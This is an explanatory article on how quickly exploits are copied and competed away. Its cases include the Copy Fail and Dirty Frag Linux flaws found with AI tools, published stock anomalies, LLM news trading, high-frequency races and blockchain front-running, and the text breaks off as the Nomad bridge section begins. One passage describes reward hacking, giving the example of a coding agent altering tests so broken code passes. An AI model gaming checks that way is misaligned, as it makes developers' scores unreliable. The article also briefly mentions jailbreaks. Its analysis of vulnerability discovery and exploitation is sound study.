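# How quickly exploits found by AI agents are copied and competed away

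## What it means for an exploit to be copied and competed away

An exploit uses a flaw in a market, program, model or test to gain something the designers did not intend. For example, a trader might buy a share on one exchange and sell it for more on another, or a hacker might take over a computer through an error in its operating system. The discoverer seldom keeps an exploit for good, because other people learn of it or find it themselves, and somebody may eventually remove the flaw. Economists call an advantage "competed away" when imitators have taken so much of it that nothing is left to gain. AI agents, which are AI models that act on their own to carry out tasks, now find and copy some exploits, and both can happen much faster than when people worked without them.

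### One exploit from discovery to closure

In 2017, a change to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on much of the world's server hardware, introduced an error that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. Nine years later, Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, found the error with the help of the company's AI tool for analysing source code and reported it to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel...*, the team started work within days on a patch, a code change that removes the flaw. Theori announced the flaw on 29 April under the name Copy Fail, along with a working demonstration.

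Others soon began using the exploit. On Friday 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ‘Copy Fail’ Linux Vulnerability Begins* reported, however, that Microsoft had seen only limited activity, most of it people testing the published demonstration. Within five days of the announcement, hundreds of other versions were circulating. In CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*, Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck described most of them as AI-made copies that added only a banner or new colours. Many others were translations of the original into another programming language.

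The copying lag is the time from the first discovery of an exploit to its use by someone else. For Copy Fail, it was about 39 days, counting from Lee's report to the CISA listing. Both ends are approximate, since Lee must have found the flaw a little before reporting it and the first attack may have come before the listing. Theori's announcement came 37 days after the report and two days before the listing.

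The closing lag is the time from the first discovery to the point where the exploit no longer works, and its end is harder to date. CyberScoop reported that the major Linux distributions (the packaged versions that people install) had issued patches before 29 April, so a remedy existed within 37 days. But a patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and a server that nobody updates stays vulnerable indefinitely. CISA urged federal agencies to install the patch within two weeks, and an agency that used all of that time would have closed the flaw 53 days after Lee's report.

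Security researchers call a software flaw with no available fix a zero-day. An n-day is a flaw that its finders or the software's makers have disclosed and fixed, but that remains on machines not yet updated. Copy Fail was a zero-day when Lee found it and an n-day by the time it appeared in CISA's catalogue.

### How an exploit reaches other people

One way to copy an exploit is to watch the discoverer use it. A trader who buys an underpriced share moves its price, and competitors can see the trade without knowing the reason for it. Attacks on computers can also leave traces, though some leave very few. Copy Fail altered the copy of a file in the machine's memory but not the original on disk, so standard monitoring tools did not detect it. A rival watching an attacked machine would have learned little.

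Condon's copycats worked from reading an announcement, but a fix can serve the same purpose because it shows which lines of code were wrong. One example is Dirty Frag, a related Linux flaw that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim reported privately on 30 April 2026. Kim and the maintainers (the developers responsible for the code) agreed on an embargo until 12 May, to keep the flaw secret until a fix was ready. Meanwhile, a maintainer put a repair for part of the problem into a public code repository, as kernel developers normally do. A developer who goes by SiCk read that change, recognised the flaw it repaired and published a working exploit on 7 May. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) described this as ordinary n-day work from a public fix, done without knowing about the embargo, and apologised to Kim. SiCk told iTnews, in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*,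 that "anyone can read code commits" and that AI played no part in the discovery.

The copying lag for Dirty Frag was therefore about a week. Kim published a full account the same day. The Record's *Dirty Frag* reports that by 8 May AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had released patches, while several other distributions were still preparing theirs. The case also shows that the line between zero-day and n-day can blur, since SiCk worked from a fix that was already public, but ordinary users had no patch to install on 7 May.

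Agents that work in teams can pass on an exploit in a third way, through a shared memory or workspace. If one coding agent leaves a shortcut in a file or notes that the whole team uses, the next agent to read them can copy the shortcut, even though the first agent didn't publish it and the second didn't search for it.

The remaining route is independent rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same exploit without learning of it from the first. Secrecy offers no protection against it. People who ran embargoes could once mostly ignore rediscovery because it was uncommon, but kernel maintainers began to report a change in the spring of 2026. In remarks reproduced by Willison (2026), the developer Willy Tarreau said the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day since the start of 2026. Most of the new reports were correct.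 Tarreau also said that two people, using perhaps slightly different tools, now reported the same bug on a daily basis, which "never happened before". In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) likewise wrote that different groups were reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. These are the impressions of people who read every report, and neither maintainer gave a count of the duplicates.

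An outsider often cannot tell whether a second exploit came from a leak or from independent discovery. SiCk wrote to a public mailing list because others might have mistaken a second exploit for a leak from inside the embargo. The difference matters because a tighter embargo can stop a leak but cannot stop someone else from discovering the exploit independently.

### What copying does to the gain

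Suppose a share costs 100 on one exchange and 101 on another. Anyone can profit by buying on the first and selling on the second, but the buying raises the lower price and the selling lowers the higher one. After enough trades the gap is gone, and the profit has been "competed away". Economists call this kind of payoff rival, meaning that it shrinks as more parties take it. The copying itself closes the exploit, so nobody has to repair anything. Stock-trading strategies similarly lose part of their excess return after publication, though over years rather than seconds.

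The gain from exploiting a software flaw is non-rival, meaning that copying does not use it up. The thousandth attacker to use Copy Fail gets the same control over a machine as the first. The same holds for a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model give output its developers trained it to refuse. Copying multiplies the harm, which continues until someone fixes the program or changes the model.

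Copying can still shorten an exploit's life indirectly. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* points out that each rediscovery makes the software's maker more likely to hear of the flaw. A short copying lag therefore tends to bring a shorter closing lag, which gives an attacker who wants to keep an exploit a reason to use it sparingly and tell no one. In the share example, traders close the price gap by taking the profit, but a software flaw closes only if someone able and willing to write a patch hears of it, and copies can circulate for a long time before that happens.

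Reward hacks do a different kind of damage, because they make scores unreliable. A reward hack is a way to earn a passing score or reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. Developers use such scores to train agents and to decide which ones to trust. If one agent in a hundred cheats, the average score is slightly too high, but if nearly all of them cheat, the score carries almost no information about which agents can program. This hurts everyone who relies on the score, including the developers of any honest agents. How far the cheating spreads depends on how many new agents pick it up from each agent that already does it.

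The trader, the attacker and the agent can all lose their lead, but looking only at that loss would miss these differences. When a trader's competitors catch up, the opportunity itself disappears. When an attacker's method becomes common knowledge, the victims are worse off than before. When an agent's inflated score no longer stands out, its developers have lost a way to measure performance.

### How long a discoverer stays alone

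A simple model gives a first estimate of how long an exploit stays with its finder when nobody leaks or publishes it. Suppose that N other parties are searching, that each has the same small chance r of finding the flaw on any given day, and that they search independently. The chance that one party has still not found it after T days is exp(−rT), where exp stands for a power of the constant e, about 2.718. For all N parties to have missed it, the chances multiply, which gives exp(−NrT). So the chance that someone else has found the flaw within T days is

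1 − exp(−NrT),

and the discoverer is alone for 1/(Nr) days on average.

The result is sensitive to both the number of other parties and the rate at which each finds the flaw, as two invented examples show. With 5 other parties and a rate of 0.0002 a day, Nr is 0.001. The discoverer can expect 1,000 days alone, and the chance that anyone else finds the flaw during a 30-day embargo is 3%. With 50 parties and a rate of 0.01 a day, Nr is 0.5. The discoverer can then expect only 2 days alone, and a second discovery within 30 days is nearly certain. Reducing that risk to 3% would require an embargo of about an hour and a half.

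Both quantities have moved in that direction. On the number of searchers, *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a real flaw in a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. On the rate, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a single automated run that validated 948 Linux flaws of the same broad type as Copy Fail for $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 each. Neither figure is an estimate of N or r, but the product of the two has very likely grown a great deal. Red-teamers, who attack a system with permission to find its flaws before others do, therefore now compete with many more searchers.

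The model's weakest assumption is that agents search independently. Fifty agents built on the same AI model tend to find the same things at the same time, so in some respects they act as a single searcher. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*. The kernel's developers have since changed their rules to reflect this. Their reporting guide, described in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), states that bugs researchers find with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Under the guide, fixes for such bugs therefore go through the public process, while the working demonstration goes privately to the maintainers.

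When many users share a model, the formula can overestimate or underestimate how long the first user has an exploit to themselves. If a popular model is capable of finding the flaw, one user's success is a sign that others are about to succeed, and the first user will have it alone for much less time than an average rate suggests. Fifty users are hardly more likely than one to find a flaw that is beyond the model's ability, so that exploit may stay secret for years. The release of a stronger model then restarts the search for everyone on the same day.

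None of this requires the model to pass information from one user to another. Developer Greg Dahlman argued, as iTnews reported, that embargoes of at most 14 days are far shorter than the time it takes to train a new model, so a flaw that one researcher discusses with an AI system is unlikely to surface in someone else's session before the embargo ends. If he is right, the duplicates come from shared ability rather than leakage. They count as independent rediscovery in the sense that neither finder learned from the other, although the two searches are not statistically independent.

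A single constant rate is also a simplification, because bugs differ in how hard they are to find and the easy ones are found first. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate at which flaws are found in a piece of software as C × t^(−α), where C is roughly the initial rate, t is time and α measures how much harder each flaw is to find than the last. In this model, discoveries become rarer but never stop, which fits a bug that lay in Linux for nine years. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found significant differences in the chance of rediscovery between types of flaw. Rediscoveries are also spread unevenly over time. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that for Android and Chrome, more than 60% of them came in the first month after the original disclosure.

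An average rate can hide large differences between flaws. In another invented case with the same 50 parties, half of all flaws have a rate of 0.02 a day and half have a rate of zero. The average is still 0.01, but the chance of a second discovery within 30 days is now about one half for a flaw picked at random. A researcher who has just found a flaw does not usually know which half it belongs to.

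The formula does not cover copying, because a copier does not search. After an announcement, anyone who can read it could use the exploit, and each new version gives later users another one to copy. No constant rate could fit both the nine years in which nobody reported Copy Fail and the five days in which hundreds of versions of it appeared. When people copy an exploit from a published description, the useful measurement is the time from publication to first use. The formula applies only before publication, while the finders keep the exploit secret.

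In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, the security engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues that the distinction is losing its importance because attackers can ask their own AI model to find flaws and no longer need to read a disclosure. He adds that the hard part is now working out which of a model's many suspected flaws are real, and that attackers probably face this bottleneck as much as defenders do. A working published demonstration already shows that the flaw is real, so reading it is probably still quicker than searching, even where searching has become easy.

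## Published stock-market anomalies

Finance offers a long record of what happens to an exploit after its discoverers publish it. Since the 1970s, researchers have published many patterns that seemed to predict which shares would do well, and price data show how each pattern performed before and after publication. In most cases, people both found and copied the patterns, and the copying took years. Studies of trading with AI models are newer and provide clearer evidence of falling profits than of copying.

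Investors expect a higher return from an investment that falls further when the whole market falls. Alpha is the part of the return left over after allowing for that risk. In the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), the simplest standard model of risk and return,

excess return = alpha + beta × market's excess return + chance,

where "excess" means above the return on a safe asset, and beta measures how strongly the investment moves with the market. If the market earns 6% more than a safe asset in a year, a strategy with a beta of 0.5 should earn 3% more. A strategy that regularly earns 5% more has an alpha of 2%.

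An anomaly is a pattern in returns that such a model does not explain. For example, companies that issue many new shares have tended to earn lower returns afterwards than companies that issue few. An investor can trade on this with a long-short portfolio, buying shares in companies that issue few and selling short those that issue many. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, which makes a profit if the price has fallen. Because the portfolio's profit depends on the difference in returns between the two groups, rises and falls in the whole market largely cancel out.

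An anomaly is an exploit only if it comes from mispricing, meaning that investors have valued some shares wrongly. It could instead be a fair reward for a risk that the model leaves out, in which case publicity should not change it, because investors would still want to be paid for bearing that risk. It could also be luck, since a researcher who tests enough patterns will find some that worked by chance, a problem known as data mining.

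### What happened to 97 predictors

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used timing to separate these explanations. They built a long-short portfolio for each of 97 stock-return predictors from 80 peer-reviewed studies and followed the returns up to 2013. They divided each predictor's history into three periods: the years the original study covered (the sample), the time between the end of the sample and publication, and the years after publication.

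| Period | Average length | Change in monthly return | A 10% return becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sample | 323 months | average of 0.582% | 10% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.150 points lower (26%) | 7.4% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.337 points lower (58%) | 4.2% |

If a pattern was pure luck, its return should vanish once the sample ends, whether or not anyone has read about it. The 26% fall between the end of the sample and publication is therefore an estimate of how much luck had inflated the original results. McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper bound because some traders hear of a finding early and may have caused part of the fall. On average, a draft appeared on SSRN, a public archive of working papers, a year before the journal article, and trading volume in the relevant stocks had already risen by about 9% before publication.

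McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference between the 58% and 26% declines, 32 percentage points, to investors who learned of the predictor from its publication. This is a lower bound, because luck could account for at most the 26% decline. If a predictor originally returned 10%, luck would explain at most 2.6 points of the decline and informed trading at least 3.2.

The subtraction is valid only if nothing else was eroding returns. But trading became much cheaper over these decades, which might have lowered the returns of every strategy, published or not. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared predictors with one another within the same month, which removes any trend common to all of them. Returns after publication were still 53% lower than in the sample. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In a January 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated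 falls of about 10% and 35%, a difference of 25 percentage points.

The decline was also slow. Returns did not fall at all in the first 12 months after the sample ended, which is hard to explain by luck alone. From then until two years after publication, they were a little over 0.2 points a month below their original level. The gap was largest in the third and fourth years after publication, at 0.41 and 0.43 points, then narrowed to 0.21 points in the fifth year and averaged 0.34 points after that. McLean and Pontiff urge caution about these yearly figures because each uses much less data than the overall averages.

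Nobody recorded when the first outsider traded on each predictor, so the copying lag is unknown. If the yearly figures are roughly right, copying had its greatest effect about seven to nine years after the researchers' data ended, whereas trading bots can compete for the same price gap within milliseconds. The study also gives no closing lag, because the predictors had been public for 13 years on average and statistical tests ruled out that their returns had disappeared.

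### Signs that traders copied

Because a falling return does not show who was trading, McLean and Pontiff also examined trading itself. Volume in the stocks a predictor selects was about 19% higher after publication than during the sample period. They also measured short interest, the share of a company's stock that short sellers have borrowed and sold. During the sample period, it was 0.14 percentage points higher among the stocks the strategy would sell than among those it would buy. After publication, that difference was about three times as large. Some investors had evidently made the same trades before publication, either because they knew the pattern or because their own methods led to the same companies, but many more did so afterward.

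After publication, a predictor's returns also began to move with those of other published predictors instead of unpublished ones. Before publication, a 1% average return on the other unpublished predictors went with a return of about 0.75% on the predictor, while returns on published predictors had no noticeable relation to it. After publication, a 1% average return on unpublished predictors went with a return of only 0.07%, and a 1% average return on other published predictors went with about 0.64%. One would expect this if the same funds trade many published strategies, since they tend to buy them all when money comes in and sell them all when it leaves. Luck in the original sample would not produce such a change. These trading patterns are better evidence of copying than the fall in returns, which has several possible causes.

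### Why some of the return survives

A trading profit is a rival payoff, so traders should keep copying a strategy until the remaining profit no longer covers the cost and risk of pursuing it. Economists call these costs and risks limits to arbitrage, where arbitrage means trading against a mispricing. One is the spread, the gap between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell a share. Another is illiquidity, which means that a large order in a small, rarely traded company moves the price before the trader has finished buying. A third is idiosyncratic risk, the chance that one company's shares move for reasons unconnected with the market or its industry. For example, a short seller may be right that a company is overpriced and still lose heavily when someone makes a takeover bid. Traders respond by taking smaller positions, which leaves some of the mispricing in place.

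McLean and Pontiff found that returns after publication were higher for portfolios concentrated in small companies, thinly traded shares and shares with high idiosyncratic risk. They ranked all stocks from 0 to 1 by idiosyncratic risk, and a portfolio whose stocks ranked 0.1 higher on average earned about 0.2 percentage points a month more, a large difference given that the average return after publication was 0.26% a month. However, portfolios with higher idiosyncratic risk had also earned more before publication, and the decline did not differ significantly by most of these measures. Returns did fall significantly more for portfolios concentrated in stocks with a high value of shares traded. The evidence that risk and trading costs keep returns high is therefore stronger than the evidence that they slow the decline.

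Predictors with high original returns also lost more. A predictor that had earned about 0.98% a month, one standard deviation above the average, lost roughly 0.2 percentage points a month more than the average predictor. Either copying or data mining could explain this pattern. Copiers would go after the most profitable strategies first, and the results that owed the most to luck would fall the most even without copying.

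Copying may also depend on the country. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere can read the same journals, so they probably don't lack the information. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to arbitrage keep national markets partly separate, and that most anomalies are real mispricing rather than products of data mining. If they are right, an exploit can survive for years after it becomes public in markets where it is hard to act on. The 32-point publication effect was measured in American stocks and may not hold elsewhere.

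Even an investor with no trading costs has to decide how much to put into a newly published anomaly alongside an ordinary market fund. The usual calculation of alpha after publication assumes the mix that turned out best, which nobody could have known in advance. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, repeated the calculation for 177 anomalies using the mix that would have been chosen from pre-publication data. The average alpha after publication was then close to zero and not statistically significant.

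Investors who read the journals had little to gain by adding any single anomaly to a portfolio, which would explain why they leave some alpha in place. Funds that combine many anomalies can still profit if they scale down their estimates to allow for luck. But in Gonçalves and colleagues' model, such funds trade too cautiously to remove the alpha completely. An exploit can therefore stop being worth using even though the mispricing behind it remains.

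### Whether publication caused the decline

The most serious challenge to McLean and Pontiff comes from patterns that a computer found without any theory. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) formed about 29,000 ratios from figures in company accounts. For each of 200 published predictors, they selected the ratios that had predicted returns over the original study's years with a t-statistic above 2, a common threshold for ruling out chance. After those years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the selected ratios kept 51%, and returns on both groups declined at about the same speed. Publication can hardly be the whole reason for the decline if ratios from a blind search faded about as much.

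Chen and colleagues also looked at the 20 kinds of ratio that had best predicted returns between 1963 and 1980. If those results had been luck, the returns would have faded from 1981 onwards, but on average they did not fall until after 2004, when they dropped to about 40% of the original level. Other researchers have attributed the later decline in anomaly returns to the rise of the internet and to investors learning from journals. A fund with the same company accounts and a fast computer could also have found the patterns independently, so the 32 points may well combine copying and rediscovery. The changes in short interest and correlation are harder to explain without copying, because McLean and Pontiff tied them to each predictor's own publication date.

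Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, offer a different reason not to attribute the whole decline to copying. They assembled 153 factors (their term for strategies of this kind) across 93 countries and found that 82.4% of the American ones held up when they tested them again. Average alpha was 0.49% a month in the original samples and 0.26% afterwards, a fall of 47%. Some fall is normal, they argue, because any estimate from limited data mixes real alpha with luck. Someone who starts out expecting zero alpha should believe only a fraction κ of the estimate:

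κ = 1 / (1 + σ² / (Tτ²)).

Here σ is the monthly volatility of the factor's return, T is the number of months in the sample, and τ measures how much true alphas differ between factors. With a typical sample of 420 months, κ is about 0.9. A factor whose alpha is one point higher than other factors' in the sample should therefore earn about 0.9 points more than them in later years.

In the data it earned only 0.26 points more after the sample ended. Jensen and colleagues conclude that traders may have competed away some of the strongest alphas, or that data mining may have exaggerated them. Their figures for the years before each original sample, when the extra alpha was 0.57 points, help a little in choosing between these explanations. Nobody could have copied a discovery before it was made, so something else must account for the drop from 0.9 to 0.57. Copying could account for the further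 drop to 0.26, although the two comparisons cover slightly different sets of factors. Estimates of the publication effect also vary widely. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Chen and Zimmermann in which returns fell by only 12% after publication, once the researchers had corrected for bias.

Copying can raise measured returns for a while. Suppose a share is worth 100 but trades at 90, and its price normally takes five years to recover. An investor who holds it earns about 2% a year from the recovery. If copiers push the price to 98 within a month, the investor earns almost 9% that month, with only about 2% left to gain. Past returns therefore look excellent just as the opportunity is closing. Penasse (2022), in *Understanding Alpha Decay*, studied this effect in widely known anomalies and found that measured alpha differed from true alpha by about 1.4% a year. The University of Luxembourg's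 *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse* (2022) gives funds that invest on environmental and social criteria as a current example, since newly popular products may show artificially high early returns.

Alpha decay is this fall in a strategy's excess return after people find or publish it. Pénasse's argument implies that average returns can hide when the decay begins. Copiers' own buying may have raised returns for a time and caused part of the delay that McLean and Pontiff observed. If so, copying began before returns fell.

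### Trading on news with language models

Language models made trading on news headlines available to almost anyone. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023, revised October 2025), Lopez-Lira and Tang asked GPT-4 whether each headline about a company was good, bad or neutral for its share price. Their simulated strategy bought shares with good overnight news, sold short those with bad news and rebuilt the portfolio each day. The headlines covered 4,123 American stocks from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not include how prices reacted to those headlines.

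The strategy earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. It worked because prices kept drifting in the direction of their initial reaction to the news for about two days. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that the strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average excess return divided by the volatility of that return, fell steeply over time.

| Period | Annualised Sharpe ratio | Spread of language models |
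|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | Before the release of GPT-3.5 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | GPT-3.5 released in March, ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | 2.33 | ChatGPT passes 1.5 billion visits a month by year-end |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | ChatGPT already in wide use |

The decline is consistent with more investors using language models to read the news, which would leave less of the drift for each. Lopez-Lira and Tang call this evidence "suggestive" and say that changing market conditions could have contributed. The timing also casts doubt on this explanation, because more than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last few weeks of 2022. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, so hardly anyone could have been running this exact strategy before then. Hedge funds did adopt other generative AI during 2022, according to research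 that Lopez-Lira and Tang cite, and that could explain part of the early fall. But the late-2021 figure is based on only three months of trading. The model's knowledge of companies also became more out of date throughout the test, which might have weakened its forecasts even if nobody had copied them.

Limits to arbitrage appear here too. After bad news, shares in large companies showed no drift, while those in small companies kept falling. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers (firms that continuously quote prices to buy and sell), could profit from the strategy. Lopez-Lira said in i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage* that the basic version had probably already stopped working.

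Later work has also found that the simple approach is now weak. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports that plain conversational prompts gave inconsistent excess returns and were barely better than chance at classifying stocks. The study compared models, prompts and sources of information but did not compare earlier years with later ones, so it cannot show whether plain prompts once worked and then stopped working.

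### Decay in strategies that AI systems produce

Models that forecast prices directly show a similar decline. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) tested TimesFM, a publicly available forecasting model, on second-by-second prices. Its Sharpe ratio fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. The researchers retrained it every week on the latest 12 months of data, so old training data should not have caused the decline. They attribute it to the market absorbing the model's signals, but the decline did not change abruptly when either version of TimesFM became public. It should probably have steepened after the release if people who downloaded the model had caused it, so the cause remains unclear.

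*Trading with the Devil* also shows how competitors could crowd one another out without copying. The researchers built many strategies on each of five public forecasting models and varied the trading rules at random. The strategies still had similar risk and return, much more similar than those of strategies built on conventional models, and the five models' results overlapped. Two firms that download the same model may therefore make similar trades without watching each other, much as researchers with the same AI tools now report the same Linux bugs. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that a firm would not notice this risk by testing its own strategy, because the risk depends on how many others are running something similar. It proposes that firms disclose which outside news feeds their trading agents rely on.

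Agents can also search for the predictors themselves. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) followed predictors from several such systems through four half-year periods from January 2024 to January 2026. RD-Agent's predictors lost noticeable predictive power in the later periods, while systems that restricted the search or kept replacing old predictors held up better. *AlphaCrafter* compares the predictors' performance over time, so it does not show whether others were trading on them. A predictor can also fade because it fitted past data too closely or because the market changed. Some designers now try to avoid crowding from the start. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called AlphaAgent that requires new predictors to be original, partly to slow alpha decay.

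The most specific estimate of how much AI speeds up decay comes from theory. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, define a signal's half-life h, the time in which its alpha falls by half, as

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ).

In this formula, θ is the rate at which the signal would fade without AI trading, and δ is the extra decay from AI trading, which grows with the number of institutions that use AI and the similarity of their predictions. Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 a month, based on the decay that McLean and Pontiff found, which gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI. If 70% of institutions use AI and the correlation between their signals is 0.6, as Meng and Chen assume, the half-life drops to 18 months. AI trading would then contribute more than twice as much decay as all other causes together.

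Nobody has observed that 18-month half-life. Meng and Chen's supporting tests are simulations calibrated to real data, including a portfolio model fitted to institutions' reported shareholdings. Their formula also makes alpha shrink towards zero at a constant rate, whereas McLean and Pontiff found that returns fell sharply after a delay and then persisted at a lower level. A direct test would need evidence like McLean and Pontiff's on human traders, such as a rise in short interest or in the correlation between funds' returns soon after a particular model or strategy became available.

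## Trading bots that race for and copy the same opportunity

Traders took years to erode most published stock-market patterns, but trading bots, programs that buy and sell without waiting for a person, can take an opportunity within milliseconds. Bots on stock exchanges race for price gaps that all of them can detect, and bots on blockchains can copy a rival's profitable transaction before it takes effect. Most of these bots are conventional programs, but since 2025 researchers have also tested AI agents that look for flaws in blockchain software on their own.

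### Price gaps that last milliseconds

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. One widely traded contract follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and so does SPY, a fund whose shares investors can buy. The two prices move together over a whole day but not over a millisecond, because one usually moves slightly before the other. When the futures price rises first, a bot can sell the futures contract and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

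*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured these gaps using data from the exchanges' own feeds. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a profile of the research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The profit from each gap stayed about the same, even though bots closed the gaps 14 times as fast.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the futures price jumps, and a share in the fund is now worth 5 cents more than its current price. The first bot to buy gains 5 cents a share. If every bot becomes ten times faster, the first to buy after a jump of the same size still gains 5 cents, because the gap between the share's value and its price depends on how far the futures price jumped. Extra speed changes only who wins and how soon. The winner's trade closes the gap, and a new one opens the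 next time the futures price jumps.

Budish (2016) argues that these gaps are built into the way exchanges work. An exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. When the futures price jumps, a trader who has offered to sell the fund at the old price tries to withdraw the offer while rivals try to accept it, and whoever's message arrives first wins. Firms therefore keep buying faster equipment, but the number of gaps does not fall. Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges collect orders for, for example, a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price. A lead of a few milliseconds would rarely matter under that system, and traders would have to compete on price.

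The time each gap took to close fell by 93%, but the flaw that produces the gaps remained. Trading on published anomalies, by contrast, became less profitable as more traders copied the strategy.

Ordinary trading records list only the orders that succeeded, so they cannot show who lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used messages from the London Stock Exchange that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data, described in NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, covered 2.2 billion messages about shares in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in autumn 2015. Each of the 100 largest stocks had about one race a minute, or roughly 500 in a trading day. The most common length of a race was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. This is how long the bots competed, so it isn't comparable with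 the fall from 97 to 7 milliseconds, which measured how long price gaps between two markets lasted.

Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can change), but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races total around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Other investors pay for this through slightly worse prices. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses, so even the fastest firms often lose.

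These firms don't need to copy each other, because they all know the strategy and watch the same prices. Each race is closer to independent rediscovery, with several firms noticing the same gap almost at once. But the simple model of rediscovery is of little use here, because a public signal starts every search at the same moment.

### Copying a transaction before it takes effect

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, adding transactions in batches called blocks. Some blockchains run smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. While a new transaction waits for the next block, other computers on the network can usually read it.

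A copying bot tests each waiting transaction on its own copy of the ledger. If the transaction would make a profit, the bot prepares a version that pays the bot's owner instead and tries to place it ahead of the original, typically by offering a higher fee. The bot can do this without analyzing why the transaction is profitable. If the copy goes through first, the opportunity may be gone before the original takes effect, and the discoverer may earn nothing.

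Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023) estimated how much money such copying could take in *The Blockchain Imitation Game*. Traders had already learned to block the simplest copies, for example by writing contracts that obey only their owner. The researchers built a tool, APE, that gets around many of these protections. They tested it on every transaction between August 2021 and July 2022 on two large blockchains, Ethereum (about 431 million transactions) and BNB Smart Chain (about 2.4 billion).

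| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions open to simple copying | 43,979 | 516,128 |
| Further transactions that APE could copy | 26,127 | 52,799 |
| Profit from simple copying | $13.87 million | $13.25 million |
| Further profit with APE | $135.08 million | $29.45 million |

APE could have profitably copied fewer than one in 4,000 transactions on either Ethereum or BNB Smart Chain, but those copies would have yielded about $192 million in total. Half of that would have come from copying 35 known thefts, 13 on Ethereum ($73.74 million) and 22 on BNB Smart Chain ($22.39 million).

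APE took an average of 0.07 seconds to produce a copy. At the time, a new block appeared about every 13 seconds on Ethereum and every 3 seconds on BNB Smart Chain. In live tests of 26 and 14 days, APE had more than 99% of the copies ready before the next block arrived, though the researchers did not send them.

The $192 million is a simulated sum, and a real copier would probably have earned less. Qin and colleagues assume that the copier decides the order of transactions in a block, and so can always go first, and that victims do not change their behaviour in response. One copy usually takes the whole payoff, so if several bots were copying the same transactions, they would bid against one another to go first, and much of the profit would probably go to whoever orders the block.

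APE cannot find new exploits because it works only from other people's transactions. Someone who discovers an exploit can avoid APE by sending the transaction privately to the operators who assemble blocks. On Ethereum, 12 of the thefts that APE could have copied were by self-described white hats, who take money from a flawed contract to protect it and then return it. Ten of those 12 transactions appear to have been sent privately.

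Qin and colleagues point out that the same tool could protect users. An operator who sees a theft waiting to enter a block could copy it, take the money first and return it to the victims. The operator wouldn't need to understand the flaw, which matters when there are only a few seconds to act.

### The Nomad bridge theft

In 2022, people and bots copied an exploit to steal from Nomad, which ran a bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains. A bridge locks a user's assets on one chain and issues equivalent tokens on another, so it can hold a lot of its users' money.

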